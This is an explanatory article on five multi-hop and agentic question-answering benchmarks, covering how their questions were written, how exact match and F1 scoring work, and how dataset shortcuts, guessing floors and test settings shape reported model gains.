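# Multi-hop and agentic question-answering benchmarks: what HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue, Bamboogle and GAIA test, and how their design shapes reported gains

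## What do the five benchmarks ask, and how is an answer scored?

Multi-hop question answering requires finding one fact and using it to find another, sometimes over several steps. Researchers test language models on this task with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Much of the evidence that models gain from search and other tools comes from five benchmarks. HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle have questions that can be answered from Wikipedia. GAIA has questions for a general assistant, which may have to browse the web, open a spreadsheet or run code to find the short answer.

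*MuSiQue* (Trivedi et al., 2021) includes the sample question "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" A reader who knows no Namibian history looks up the first president, Sam Nujoma, and then his successor, Hifikepunye Pohamba. Each lookup is a hop, a step that finds a fact needed for the next step or the final answer. Nujoma is the bridge entity, the person, place or thing that links one hop to the next but isn't named in the question.

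The question is hard mostly because it never mentions Nujoma. The usual way to give a model documents is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program called a retriever fetches passages for the question and the model uses them to answer. The simplest form of RAG uses the question itself as the search query. That works if the answer is in text that resembles the question, but a passage about Pohamba may mention only that he took over from Nujoma. According to *T-Search* (2026), the assumption that one query is enough first failed with HotpotQA.

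MuSiQue supplies 20 paragraphs with each question, so the model does not have to search for them. For the Namibia question, two are supporting paragraphs, which the benchmark's makers marked as needed for the answer. The other 18 are distractors, which look similar but are not needed.

A question designed to need two hops may need only one if a single passage supplies the answer. For example, a page listing the country's presidents in order would be enough to answer the question about Namibia. *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation* (Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt, 2022) gives the similar example of asking who was US president in the year the Second World War began. This takes two facts, unless one passage describes Roosevelt as the president at the start of the war. A shortcut is any way to reach the right answer that skips an intended hop.

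The meaning of "hop" also varies by dataset. Mavi and colleagues point out that in some datasets it means moving between documents, and in others moving between sections of one long document. Not every multi-hop question forms a chain, either. *HOTPOTQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) includes comparison questions such as "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?" This takes two lookups, but neither helps with the other, because both names are in the question and there is no bridge entity to find.

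### Four ways to test a model

In a closed-book test, the model sees only the question, so its correct answers come from parametric knowledge (what it learned in training) or an occasional lucky guess.

The second way is to supply the paragraphs, as MuSiQue does. HotpotQA's "distractor" setting gives ten in shuffled order, two supporting and eight distractors. This tests reading and combining, since the evidence is always included. Researchers sometimes supply only the supporting paragraphs. The resulting score is an upper limit for a system that searches once, but a system that searches repeatedly can exceed it, as *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) found on scientific questions.

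Third, the model can use a retriever over a fixed corpus of passages. HotpotQA's "full wiki" setting uses the first paragraph of every English Wikipedia article, more than five million in all. Other fixed corpora are far smaller. *ConRAG* (2026) pools the supporting and distractor paragraphs of its own 1,000 test questions per benchmark, which makes 9,811 passages for HotpotQA, about 500 times fewer than in the full wiki setting.

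Last, the model can be an agent on the live web, choosing its own searches and other tool calls over several turns. GAIA is designed for something like this. One of the sample questions in *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) is how many patients a particular acne trial enrolled according to the US National Institutes of Health website. The answer is 90, and the obvious way to find it is to look on that website.

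Agents do not need the live web, however, and many papers run them over a fixed corpus. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one such setup. The prompt tells the model to reason first and, whenever it lacks a fact, to write a search query between two special markers. At the closing marker, the software around the model stops it, sends the query to the retriever and adds the top three passages to the text. The model reads them, reasons again, and writes either another query or a final answer. If it writes neither, the software adds a line telling it that its action was wrong and to think again. The loop ends when the model answers or reaches its limit on actions. The software that supplies the tools, the prompt and this limit is called the scaffold.

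An agent working as intended would answer the Namibia question by searching for the first president, finding Nujoma, and then searching for his successor. But the Search-R1 prompt also lets the model answer immediately if it judges that it needs no more information, so an agent that can already recall Pohamba can skip both searches. According to *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), models in standard settings often answer from memory without searching.

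*CORTEX* (2026) shows how much scores can differ between these settings. It tested the same models on one set of two-document questions in four ways. On its bridge questions, the best closed-book score was 47.2%, from GPT-5.4. Letting models search once, over a pool of 6,000 candidates, added between 0.3 and 37.6 points. Repeated searching raised most models' scores further, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by 13.2 points. When given the two source documents, GPT-5.4 reached 96.1%.

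### Exact match and answer F1

The four Wikipedia benchmarks expect an answer of a few words, and the two standard scores compare it with a reference answer as a string. Both go back to *SQuAD* (2016), an earlier dataset of questions about single Wikipedia paragraphs. *Bactrainus* (2025) writes out the official HotpotQA version. It starts with a clean-up function $N$ that lowercases the text, removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and collapses extra spaces. For a model's answer $\hat a$ and a reference answer $a$, exact match (EM) is

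$$\mathrm{EM}(\hat a, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N(\hat a) = N(a) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Answer F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Let $T(\cdot)$ be the collection of words left after clean-up, with repeats counted, and let $c$ be the number of words the two answers share. Then

$$P = \frac{c}{|T(\hat a)|}, \qquad R = \frac{c}{|T(a)|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

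Precision $P$ is the share of words in the model's answer that also appear in the reference answer, and recall $R$ is the share of words in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer. F1 is 0 when the two answers share no words. A benchmark score is the average over all questions. If a question has several reference answers, the best match counts.

Suppose the model answers the Namibia question with "President Hifikepunye Pohamba" and the reference is "Hifikepunye Pohamba". A person would accept this answer, but its EM is 0 because the strings differ. Two of the model's three words match the reference, so $P = 2/3$, and both reference words appear in the answer, so $R = 1$. That gives $F_1 = 0.8$.

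A wrong answer can also score well on word overlap. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced 2WikiMultihopQA, gives the example "Who is the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter?" The answer is John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter, and the bridge entity is his son, the 6th Earl. A model that stops after one hop and answers "John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter" gets five of the six words right. Its F1 is 0.83, higher than that of the correct answer about Namibia, while EM correctly gives it 0. This is an extreme case, but family names and titles often recur in questions of this kind.

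Human answers also fall short of 100 on these scales, scoring 77.0 EM and 86.8 F1 on SQuAD's test set. Most mismatches came from including or leaving out nonessential words, as in "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough".

HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA can also score the evidence. The model has to list the sentences it relied on, and a much harder joint score combines that list with the answer. On HotpotQA's development questions, with ten paragraphs supplied, the baseline model of Yang and colleagues got 44.4% of answers exactly right, but only 11.6% with exactly the right sentences as well. The crowd workers who wrote the questions scored 52.3% on the joint measure when compared with other workers, so some of the gap between the two scores is disagreement over which sentences count. Many later papers on search agents, including Search-R1, report only the answer score.

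GAIA uses what Mialon and colleagues call quasi exact match. The scorer cleans up answers before comparing them, using different rules for numbers, strings and lists. The prompt specifies the answer format, including that numbers should omit thousands separators and units.

A language-model judge instead decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (Zarrinkia, Srinivasan and Thomo, 2026) uses one as a fallback when string matching fails, for pairs like "NYC" and "New York City", which score 0 under both EM and F1. On the same 500 HotpotQA answers, the paper's Llama-3.3-70B baseline has an EM of 56.6, an F1 of 67.9 and a judge-assisted accuracy of 78.0.

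### The benchmarks side by side

| Benchmark | Year | Questions | Source | Intended hops | How the makers wrote the questions | What the model gets | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2018 | 112,779 | Wikipedia | 2 | Crowd workers wrote a question about a pair of paragraphs | 10 paragraphs, or all of Wikipedia's first paragraphs to search | EM, F1 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 2020 | 192,606 | Wikipedia and the Wikidata database | 2 or 4 | A program filled in templates | 10 paragraphs | EM, F1 |
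| MuSiQue | 2021 | 24,814 | Five existing single-hop datasets based on Wikipedia | 2 to 4 | A program chained single-hop questions; crowd workers reworded them | 20 paragraphs | F1 |
| Bamboogle | 2022 | 125 | Wikipedia | 2 | Annotators wrote them by hand | The question alone | EM, in tests by Jin and colleagues |
| GAIA | 2023 | 466 | Open web and attached files | No hop count; three levels by steps and tools | Annotators wrote them by hand | The question, sometimes a file, and any tools | Quasi exact match |

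Most of the questions in HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue are training data. HotpotQA has 7,405 held-out questions for each of its two test settings. MuSiQue's question count covers only answerable questions, and a second version pairs each with an unanswerable counterpart. Papers often test on a sample of the questions not used for training. *ARBOR* (2026), a paper on training search agents, uses 200 questions from each of these three benchmarks and all 125 from Bamboogle. GAIA's makers published the answers to 166 questions and kept the answers to the other 300 private for a public leaderboard.

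The "what the model gets" column describes each benchmark's original design, which later work often ignores. Jin and colleagues discard the supplied paragraphs and have the model search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so their MuSiQue scores and those of Trivedi and colleagues come from quite different tests that share questions.

A twelve-point gain on multi-hop question answering may come from better search, as most readers will assume, but it may also come from better reasoning over the same retrieved text, a model that can answer more questions without searching, or an easier test. Zarrinkia and colleagues kept the retrieved text fixed and changed only the prompt, asking the model to rewrite the question as a database query before answering. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA rose from 31.4% to 45.6%. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested models with and without tools on BrowseComp, a benchmark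 of facts that are hard to find on the web, and counted a question as solved if any of four tries succeeded. MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had similar scores with tools, 73.0 and 69.8, but scored 44.5 and 20.4 without them. On the same HotpotQA development questions, the baseline of Yang and colleagues had an answer F1 of 58.3 when it was given ten paragraphs and 34.4 when a simple retriever first had to find the paragraphs in Wikipedia.

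## How many HotpotQA questions need two steps?

Yang and colleagues read 100 questions from HotpotQA's development and test sets and judged that 92 needed multi-hop reasoning. A year later Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, read 100 bridge questions, the benchmark's main type, and judged that only 27 did. Yang and colleagues sorted questions by the reasoning the wording seems to call for, while Min and colleagues also checked whether a reader could pick out the answer from the ten paragraphs that come with each question without making the first hop.

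### Writing and sorting the questions

In pilot studies, Yang and colleagues gave crowd workers arbitrary sets of Wikipedia paragraphs, and for most sets the workers could not think of a meaningful multi-hop question. The team solved this by using the links between articles. They took the first paragraph of every article in an October 2017 copy of English Wikipedia and recorded which other articles it linked to. If the paragraph on Radiohead links to the article on Thom Yorke, then Yorke can be the bridge entity in "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" Thousands of articles link to a country but have little in common with it, and few workers can write a good question about the IPv4 internet protocol, so the team limited bridge entities to hand-picked kinds of page.

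For three quarters of the questions, the software drew a pair of linked paragraphs. For the rest, it drew two entries from one of 42 lists of similar things, such as high mountains, and asked for a comparison. A paid worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk then wrote a question about both paragraphs, gave the answer and marked the sentences that determine it. Some comparisons had to be yes/no questions, because other comparisons can sometimes be answered from one article. For example, a reader with only the Iron Maiden article can answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?", but needs both articles to answer "Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?"

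One bridge question asks for the former band of a member of the rock band Mother Love Bone who died just before its debut album came out. The paragraph on Mother Love Bone identifies him as the singer Andrew Wood. According to a paragraph on the album *Return to Olympus*, he had also sung in Malfunkshun, which is the answer. The worker marked five supporting sentences, three in one paragraph and two in the other.

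Workers could still write questions that one paragraph answers under this procedure. To find these, Yang and colleagues read three to ten questions from each of the most productive workers, who together wrote more than 70% of the data. If an overwhelming share needed only one paragraph, they put all of that worker's questions into a set called "train-easy", which has 18,089 questions. They then trained a strong 2018 question-answering model on two thirds of the remaining questions at a time and tested it on the other third. The model answered 60% of these remaining questions correctly and with high confidence, and those 56,814 questions became "train-medium".

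That left 37,876 "hard" questions, which the team split at random into 15,661 for training, 7,405 for development, and 7,405 for each of the two test sets. So the 2018 model got every development and test question wrong or was unsure about it. This selected for difficulty but hardly for the number of hops. By the team's count, 93.3% of the medium questions were multi-hop, compared with 92.0% of the development questions.

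Yang and colleagues' count of questions that need two steps includes some that can be answered in one. In one type, which made up 15 of the 100 sampled questions, several properties have to point to the same person. Their example asks which former Pittsburgh Pirates player had the nickname "The Cobra". The first sentence of the paragraph on Dave Parker gives the nickname, so a reader can answer without checking that he played for the Pirates.

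### Baselines in the two settings

Yang and colleagues chose the eight distractors for each question by using the question as a search query and taking the best matches by TF-IDF, which scores shared words and gives rare ones more weight. In the full-wiki setting, a similar search also had to find the source paragraphs, and the model read the top ten results. On the test sets, the baseline scored 45.5 EM and 59.0 F1 with distractors, and 25.2 EM and 34.4 F1 in full wiki.

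Almost all of the drop came from bridge questions. On the development set, F1 fell from 59.1 to 30.4 on bridge questions and from 55.1 to 50.7 on comparison questions. A bridge question does not name one of the things to look up. Across both types, the search put only about 56% of the needed paragraphs in its top ten.

To estimate human performance, at least three more workers answered each of 1,000 sampled questions. The question writer's answer, scored against the closest of theirs, had an average F1 of 91.4. Because the writer had the two source paragraphs at hand, this score does not measure how well people would do if they had to search Wikipedia.

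There was already a hint in 2018 that the distractors were weak. When Yang and colleagues removed them and gave the baseline only the two source paragraphs, its development F1 rose from 58.3 to 63.6.

### Getting the answer in one step

The paper that introduced MuSiQue, by Trivedi and colleagues, analyzes a HotpotQA question that asks for the famous satirical novel by the writer of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The intended route is to find that Kurt Vonnegut wrote the book and then look up his best-known satire. But the supplied paragraphs mention only one person known for a satirical novel, so a model that ignores *Armageddon in Retrospect* and looks for any satirical novel will get the answer right. If the paragraphs mentioned three novelists, each known for a satire, the model would have to know which of them wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*.

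Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, estimated how common this is by building models that cannot combine sentences. Their models score every sentence against the question separately and pick the best one, which counts as correct if it contains the answer. Random picking succeeds for 5.4% of HotpotQA's development questions. A simple model reached 45.4%, and one that also matches individual words in the question and the sentence reached 57.2%. (On SQuAD, where most questions need only one sentence, it reached 88.0%.)

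One of their examples asks in which city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The sentence with the answer says that the Oberoi Group is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi. It shares so many words with the question that a model doesn't have to learn how the family and the company are connected. Still, 57.2% probably overstates what a one-step model could do, because finding the right sentence is easier than giving the answer, and some sentences contain several plausible answers.

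Min and colleagues built a model that did have to give the answer. It uses BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to read the question with one paragraph at a time. For each paragraph, it produces an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph is to hold no answer. It then takes the answer from the paragraph with the lowest score. Information never passes from one paragraph to another. The model had an F1 of 67.1 in the distractor setting, compared with 69.8 on the hidden test set for the best system on the public leaderboard in March 2019.

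The model often only had to find an answer of the right type. Min and colleagues cut every question to five words, starting with the question word, so a question about an actress's later career became "What government position was held". F1 fell to 52.1, still most of the original score.

People can do this too. Graduate students in language processing answered 200 bridge questions with all ten paragraphs and scored 87.4 F1. Others answered the same questions without the paragraph needed for the first hop, and scored 82.1. The 100 bridge questions that Min and colleagues read by hand show why the missing paragraph mattered so little:

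| What the reader needs, given the ten paragraphs | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both hops | 27 | The city of the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology. Several universities appear in the paragraphs. |
| One hop, because the distractors are weak | 35 | The government post of the actress who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell*. Only one actress in the paragraphs held such a post. |
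| One hop, because part of the question is redundant | 26 | The industrialist, a pioneer of American shipbuilding, who founded Kaiser Ventures. The company had one founder. |
| One hop, because the question has only one step | 8 | The release date of an album by the band Poison. |
| Not counted: wrong or ambiguous reference answer | 4 | |

Comparison questions need two steps much more often. Min and colleagues sorted them with automatic rules and found that 45% need both paragraphs, 36% may need both, and 17% need only one. An example of the last group is "Which writer was from England, Henry Roth or Robert Erskine Childers?" The one-paragraph model scored 70.5 F1 on questions that need one paragraph and 54.5 on those that need both, which is close to guessing between two options.

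Based on these samples, roughly 31% to 38% of all questions in the distractor setting need both paragraphs. This assumes that 27% of the bridge questions need both, as do between 45% and 81% of the comparison questions, which make up about 21% of the development set. Because the sample has only 100 bridge questions, the total could easily be seven points higher or lower.

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, found shortcuts in 26 of 50 bridge questions and tested whether models used them. They added fake paragraphs that contain a wrong answer to the last step. One question asks for the headquarters of the company that once employed the singer Sachin Warrier. The company is Tata Consultancy Services, in Mumbai. The fake paragraph copies the one on Tata but changes the company's name and moves the headquarters to Delhi. Warrier never worked for the invented company, so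 anyone who makes the first hop will see that the answer is still Mumbai. The baseline's exact-match score fell from 42.3 to 26.7. Training on questions with fake paragraphs raised it to 37.7.

Min and colleagues saw a similar recovery when they replaced the original distractors with paragraphs likely to mislead their own model. Its F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8, then rose to 60.1 after they retrained it on distractors like these. The model still read one paragraph at a time, so it must have found other one-step cues. Better distractors are therefore hard to produce automatically. Stronger models also relied on such cues. XLNet, a successor to BERT, scored 72 F1, but Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, attributed only 18 of those points to combining facts.

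### Can systems answer the two halves?

A model that takes both steps should be able to answer each one as a separate question. In *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...*, Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) tested three leading systems this way. A program split bridge questions into two sub-questions, with the bridge entity as the answer to the first. Annotators then corrected the results and removed questions that didn't need two hops, which left 1,000 from the development set.

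One question asks in what year Guns N' Roses did a promo for a film in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York police detective. The system correctly answered 1999, but when asked for the film, it named *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*. It could have found the year by looking near the band's name.

Depending on the system, 49.8% to 60.4% of the questions it answered correctly had at least one of two sub-questions that it got wrong. Exact-match scoring inflates these numbers because it marks "City of Angels" wrong when the reference answer is "City of Angels (film)". With a looser rule that accepts most partial matches, the range is roughly 38% to 49%.

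Not all of these failures are shortcuts. In the most common pattern, on 18% to 19% of all questions, the system got the first half wrong and the second half right, as it would if it had skipped the first hop. But on another 9% to 17%, it got the whole question right and the second half wrong, even though both have the same answer. Sensitivity to wording seems a more likely explanation there. The study is good evidence that the systems often skipped the first hop, but the headline failure rate overstates how often.

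### Does searching all of Wikipedia remove the shortcuts?

The shortcuts found in the 2019 studies may come from giving the model only ten paragraphs. Wikipedia has many actresses who held government posts and many authors known for a satire, so a model that searches all of it can't pick the only candidate of the right type. Min and colleagues make this point, and their one-paragraph model fell from 67.1 F1 with distractors to 38.4 in the full-wiki setting.

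They also tested what caused the drop. Giving the model 500 retrieved paragraphs instead of ten barely raised the score, to 39.1. Adding the two source paragraphs to the 500 raised it to 53.1. So about half of the drop, 14 points, came from the search failing to find the source paragraphs. The other 14 came from having hundreds of competing paragraphs instead of eight, and only this half supports the reply. With the extra competition alone, the model kept nearly four fifths of its one-step score.

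The hand-sorted questions give a similar result. The 35 with weak distractors may need both hops when the model must search all of Wikipedia, but the 26 with redundant details and the 8 with a single step won't. If 62% of bridge questions need both hops, the earlier calculation puts the share that needs both paragraphs at 58% to 66%. This is an upper estimate, since it assumes that every weak-distractor question would need both hops.

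The full-wiki setting does make the first hop matter more for searching. Min and colleagues give the example of a question about the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve protects. The answer, "pygmy chimpanzee", is in the paragraph on the bonobo, which the question never mentions. Given only ten paragraphs, a reader can look for the only animal. In full wiki, a search program that matches words can't find the bonobo paragraph until the system has identified the animal. For questions like this, full wiki mostly tests whether a system can work out what to search for next.

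### Scores since 2025

Leading models have little left to gain in the distractor setting. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, used 250 random HotpotQA questions as a reading test and checked by hand every one that at least one leading model got wrong. They removed 66 as badly written, mostly because too many answers would be acceptable, and corrected the reference answer to 6 more. Models had made an average of 26.4 errors on the original 250 questions. On the remaining 184 they averaged 2.3, and OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet made none. The cleaning favours the models somewhat, since nobody checked the questions that all of them had answered as expected. Even so, 91% of the apparent errors were due to flaws in the benchmark. A model could also get a perfect score here while taking every available shortcut.

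Recent scores are lower when models have to search. In *Hi-Q*, Kim, Park and Han (2026) tested a method that tries the whole question first and splits it only if the retrieved text doesn't answer it. They used 1,000 development questions, searched all 5.2 million first paragraphs, and had GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, write the answers. The method reached 57.4 EM and 69.9 F1. The best full-wiki F1 on the leaderboard in early 2019 was 48.9.

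On a pool of just 9,811 paragraphs, the same method scored 64.3 EM and 77.4 F1. A single search with the original question scored 57.3 and 71.0 on that pool, and its top five results included 94.5% of the supporting paragraphs. Kim and colleagues give no single-search score for the full corpus, so it isn't clear how much the extra steps add there, where they should matter most.

In *GRASP*, Jenkins, Korlakai Vinayak and Hu (2026) used a small pool of this kind with a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash. The best system they tested reached 67.8 EM and 80.7 F1. They call HotpotQA in this setting "the least informative dataset" in their experiments.

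Part of the 32-point gap between 67.8 and a perfect EM score comes from questions with several acceptable answers and from correct answers in different words, so it is not all room for improvement. Counting correct answers in different words gave Llama-3.3-70B 21 more points when Zarrinkia and colleagues added a language-model judge. The clearest room for improvement is in the full-wiki setting, where Kim and colleagues' system left 18% of the supporting paragraphs out of its top five results.

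## What do 2WikiMultihopQA's template questions test?

HotpotQA's crowd workers could write a question that skipped a step without anyone noticing. For 2WikiMultihopQA, Ho and colleagues used a program to write questions from facts in a database, check each one for the intended steps, and record the facts that lead to the answer. The checks remove some shortcuts, but about half of the questions have only two possible answers, and the wording is so regular that a classifier can break most questions into parts.

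### From database facts to a question

The database is Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia that stores facts as triples of subject, property and object, such as (Abraham Lincoln, mother, Nancy Hanks Lincoln). Ho and colleagues used copies of Wikidata and Wikipedia from around the start of 2020, and took the summary at the top of each Wikipedia article as the paragraph on its topic.

They then prepared templates with slots for names. For comparison questions, they replaced the names in HotpotQA's 17,456 comparison training questions with labels such as "person" and started from the resulting patterns. They discarded patterns for questions that a reader can answer from one paragraph, following the categories of Min and colleagues. They wrote the templates for the other question types by hand.

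To generate the question about the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter, the program picks the 7th Earl at random and follows the property "father" to the 6th Earl, the bridge entity. It follows "father" again to the 5th Earl, the answer. It then checks that the Wikipedia paragraph on the 7th Earl names the 6th but not the 5th, and that the paragraph on the 6th names the 5th but not the 7th. If both paragraphs pass, the program fills in a template.

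So no single paragraph connects the name in the question to the answer. A reader can still skip the first hop by looking for any plausible answer in the paragraph on the 6th Earl, as in HotpotQA. To make this harder, Ho and colleagues retrieved the 50 paragraphs most similar to the question and kept as distractors only those about the same type of thing as the supporting paragraphs. For example, a question about two people comes with distractors about other people.

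For a comparison question, the program draws two entities of the same type, finds a property that both have, and requires each entity's paragraph to contain that entity's value for the property. Two random films rarely come from the same country, so the answer to most yes/no questions was "no" until Ho and colleagues balanced them. They also removed ties and questions with several right answers.

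The word "grandfather" comes from a logical rule:

$$\mathrm{father}(a,b) \land \mathrm{father}(b,c) \Rightarrow \mathrm{paternal\ grandfather}(a,c).$$

The dataset uses 28 such rules, 24 about families and four about doctoral students and their advisers. A rule-mining program called AMIE proposed candidates, which Ho and colleagues checked by hand. Some rules have exceptions. For example, a student usually studied where the adviser works, but not always, so Ho and colleagues also looked up the inferred fact in Wikidata. They dropped the rule that derives nationality from birthplace because most summaries of people state their nationality anyway.

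### Four types of question

| Type | Example | Lookups | Questions | Share of all | Share of development set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional | Why did the founder of Versus die? | 2, in sequence | 86,979 | 45.2% | 41.6% |
| Comparison | Who lived longer, Theodor Haecker or Harry Vaughan Watkins? | 2, independent | 57,989 | 30.1% | 24.2% |
| Bridge-comparison | Are the directors of *FAQ: Frequently Asked Questions* and *The Big Money* from the same country? | 4, in two chains | 40,160 | 20.9% | 21.9% |
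| Inference | Who is the grandchild of Dambar Shah? | 2, in sequence | 7,478 | 3.9% | 12.3% |

The development-set shares come from the counts for three of the types in *TreeHop* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The remaining 3,040 of the 12,576 questions are plain comparison questions. *ConRAG* counts 6,785 compositional and inference questions in the same set, which matches *TreeHop*'s total for those two types.

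Compositional and inference questions both require a chain of two facts. A compositional question states both links ("the founder of", "why did ... die"), while an inference question states only the combined relation, so answering "Who is the grandchild of ...?" requires knowing that a grandchild is a child's child. There are few inference questions because the program used only relations with a single recorded value, such as a person with one listed child. Otherwise a question could have several answers.

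All 40,160 bridge-comparison questions are about films. They ask about the director's or producer's date of birth, date of death or citizenship. They come from 62 templates, an average of about 650 questions per template.

### Scoring the reasoning path

Each question comes with its evidence, the triples that lead to the answer. For the 7th Earl these are (7th Earl, father, 6th Earl) and (6th Earl, father, 5th Earl). In the full task, a model has to give the answer, the supporting sentences and the triples. The joint F1 uses the same formula as answer F1, with the three precisions and the three recalls multiplied together:

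$$P = P_{\mathrm{ans}}P_{\mathrm{sent}}P_{\mathrm{evi}}, \qquad R = R_{\mathrm{ans}}R_{\mathrm{sent}}R_{\mathrm{evi}}.$$

Suppose a model gives the right answer, lists both supporting sentences plus one it didn't need, and gets one of its two triples wrong. Then $P = 1 \times 2/3 \times 1/2 = 1/3$ and $R = 1 \times 1 \times 1/2 = 1/2$, so the joint F1 is 0.4. Joint EM is 0 because all three parts must be exactly right.

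Ho and colleagues' baseline, adapted from HotpotQA's, scored an answer F1 of 43.9 on the test set but a joint F1 of only 5.4. Graduate students averaged a joint F1 of 66.7 on 100 test questions. They often lost points on the triples because Wikidata may list a person under a different name from the one they wrote.

A year later, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2021) raised the joint F1 to 59.0 in *Decomposing Complex Questions Makes Multi-Hop QA Easier and More Interpretable*. Their system first predicts the question's type, the names in it and the relations it asks about, choosing the relations from the 35 labels that occur in the dataset's evidence. It then answers one simple question per relation. A version that picked out the relation words from the question, without the list of labels, had almost the same answer F1 on the development set (73.8 instead of 74.5), but its joint F1 was 21.8 instead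 of 60.2. So the questions' regular wording was enough for finding the answers, but a large part of the joint score depends on using Wikidata's names for relations.

### What the filter guarantees

Ho and colleagues used a single-hop model based on BERT to choose the development and test questions. The model was like the one Min and colleagues had tried on HotpotQA. As HotpotQA's makers had done, they tested it only on questions held out of its training, in this case a fifth of the data at a time. Its average F1 was 86.7. They put the 154,878 questions it solved, 80% of the dataset, into the training data. They split the remaining 37,728 equally among a hard training set, a development set and a test set, balancing the question types.

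Despite the checks on the text, a model that never combines paragraphs therefore solved four fifths of the questions. If the three hard sets have about the same mix of types, the model failed roughly 62% of inference questions, but only 16% to 21% of each of the other types. This is why inference questions are three times as common in the development set as in the whole dataset.

The filter guarantees that one trained copy of one 2020 model failed each development and test question, but a question can meet this condition without needing two hops. The model may have made an unlucky choice between two options, or the reference answer may be wrong. When Ho and colleagues checked 100 training questions by hand, they found eight in which the Wikipedia text did not support the Wikidata fact. They also describe a case in which Wikidata lists Hrant Dink as Rakel Dink's husband, but the program matched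 this fact to a sentence about her heading the Hrant Dink Foundation, with no reference to a marriage. A model that reads carefully will tend to fail such questions, so they are probably more common in the development and test sets than in the training set.

The filter also tested reading rather than memory. In *Retrieval as Reasoning*, Ming, Li and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.1, a recent Chinese model, the first 500 questions of each benchmark without any documents. It scored 54.6 EM and 63.8 F1 on 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with 44.2 and 55.1 on HotpotQA. In 2020, HotpotQA's baseline model, which was given the paragraphs, did worse on 2WikiMultihopQA, with an answer F1 of 41.0 compared with 58.5 on HotpotQA. Ho and colleagues took that result as a sign that their questions were harder, but they are easier for a model that has memorised much of Wikipedia.

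### How much a guesser scores

Comparison and bridge-comparison questions either name two options or ask for yes or no. Fu and colleagues' system reflects this: its last step chooses among only four outcomes, which are "equal", "not equal", the first option and the second. A guesser who picks one of the two possible answers is right half the time, and is almost never right on the other questions. The expected EM is therefore half the share of two-way questions:

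| Questions | Number | Two-way | Guesser's EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 192,606 | 98,149 (51.0%) | 25.5% |
| Development set | 12,576 | 5,791 (46.0%) | 23.0% |
| Development set without plain comparisons | 9,536 | 2,751 (28.8%) | 14.4% |
| Sample with extra two-way questions | 498 | 338 (67.9%) | 33.9% |

Most papers test on development questions, so 23% is the usual floor. Search-R1's closed-book baseline scored 25.0, barely above it. Li and colleagues used the version without plain comparison questions because answering those does not require a search that builds on an earlier one. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used the 498-question sample to test how well models reproduce the intended reasoning steps. Two papers that both report results on 2WikiMultihopQA can have floors almost 20 points apart.

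A trained model can also do worse than chance. On the test set, the baseline of Ho and colleagues scored 26.5 EM on comparison questions and 18.5 on bridge-comparison questions, where a coin flip would score 50. The filter probably explains part of this, because it moved questions the single-hop model guessed right into the training data and left those where the obvious guess is wrong.

Guessing also distorts comparisons between question types. GLM-5.1's closed-book F1 was 81.5 on comparison questions, 68.9 on bridge-comparison, 64.3 on inference and 52.3 on compositional. If the model either can answer a two-way question or picks one of the two options at random, it could answer about 63% of the comparison questions and 38% of the bridge-comparison questions. Bridge-comparison questions were therefore probably harder for it than compositional ones, despite the higher score. The estimate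 is rough because F1 gives partial credit for film titles that share words.

For the same reason, two-way questions understate real progress. A method that lets a model find the answer instead of guessing adds only half a point per question on average. But a model that abstains gets no points, so a method can raise the score just by making the model always choose.

### What regular wording makes easy

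A model that has seen thousands of questions of the form "Which film has the director born first, ... or ...?" may learn the pattern instead of the reasoning. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering*. In the development set, they replaced words like "first" with their opposites in comparison questions and asked only one of the steps in bridge questions. Their model's exact-match score fell from 72.0 to 37.1, although a one-step question should be easier. They report only the combined result, so it isn't clear which change lowered the score more.

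They also found that the answers to comparison questions are mostly in the first sentence of a paragraph, where Wikipedia gives dates and nationalities. Adding one unrelated sentence to each paragraph cut the model's EM by 13%. These results are for a model trained on the dataset, and large language models not trained on these templates may rely on them less.

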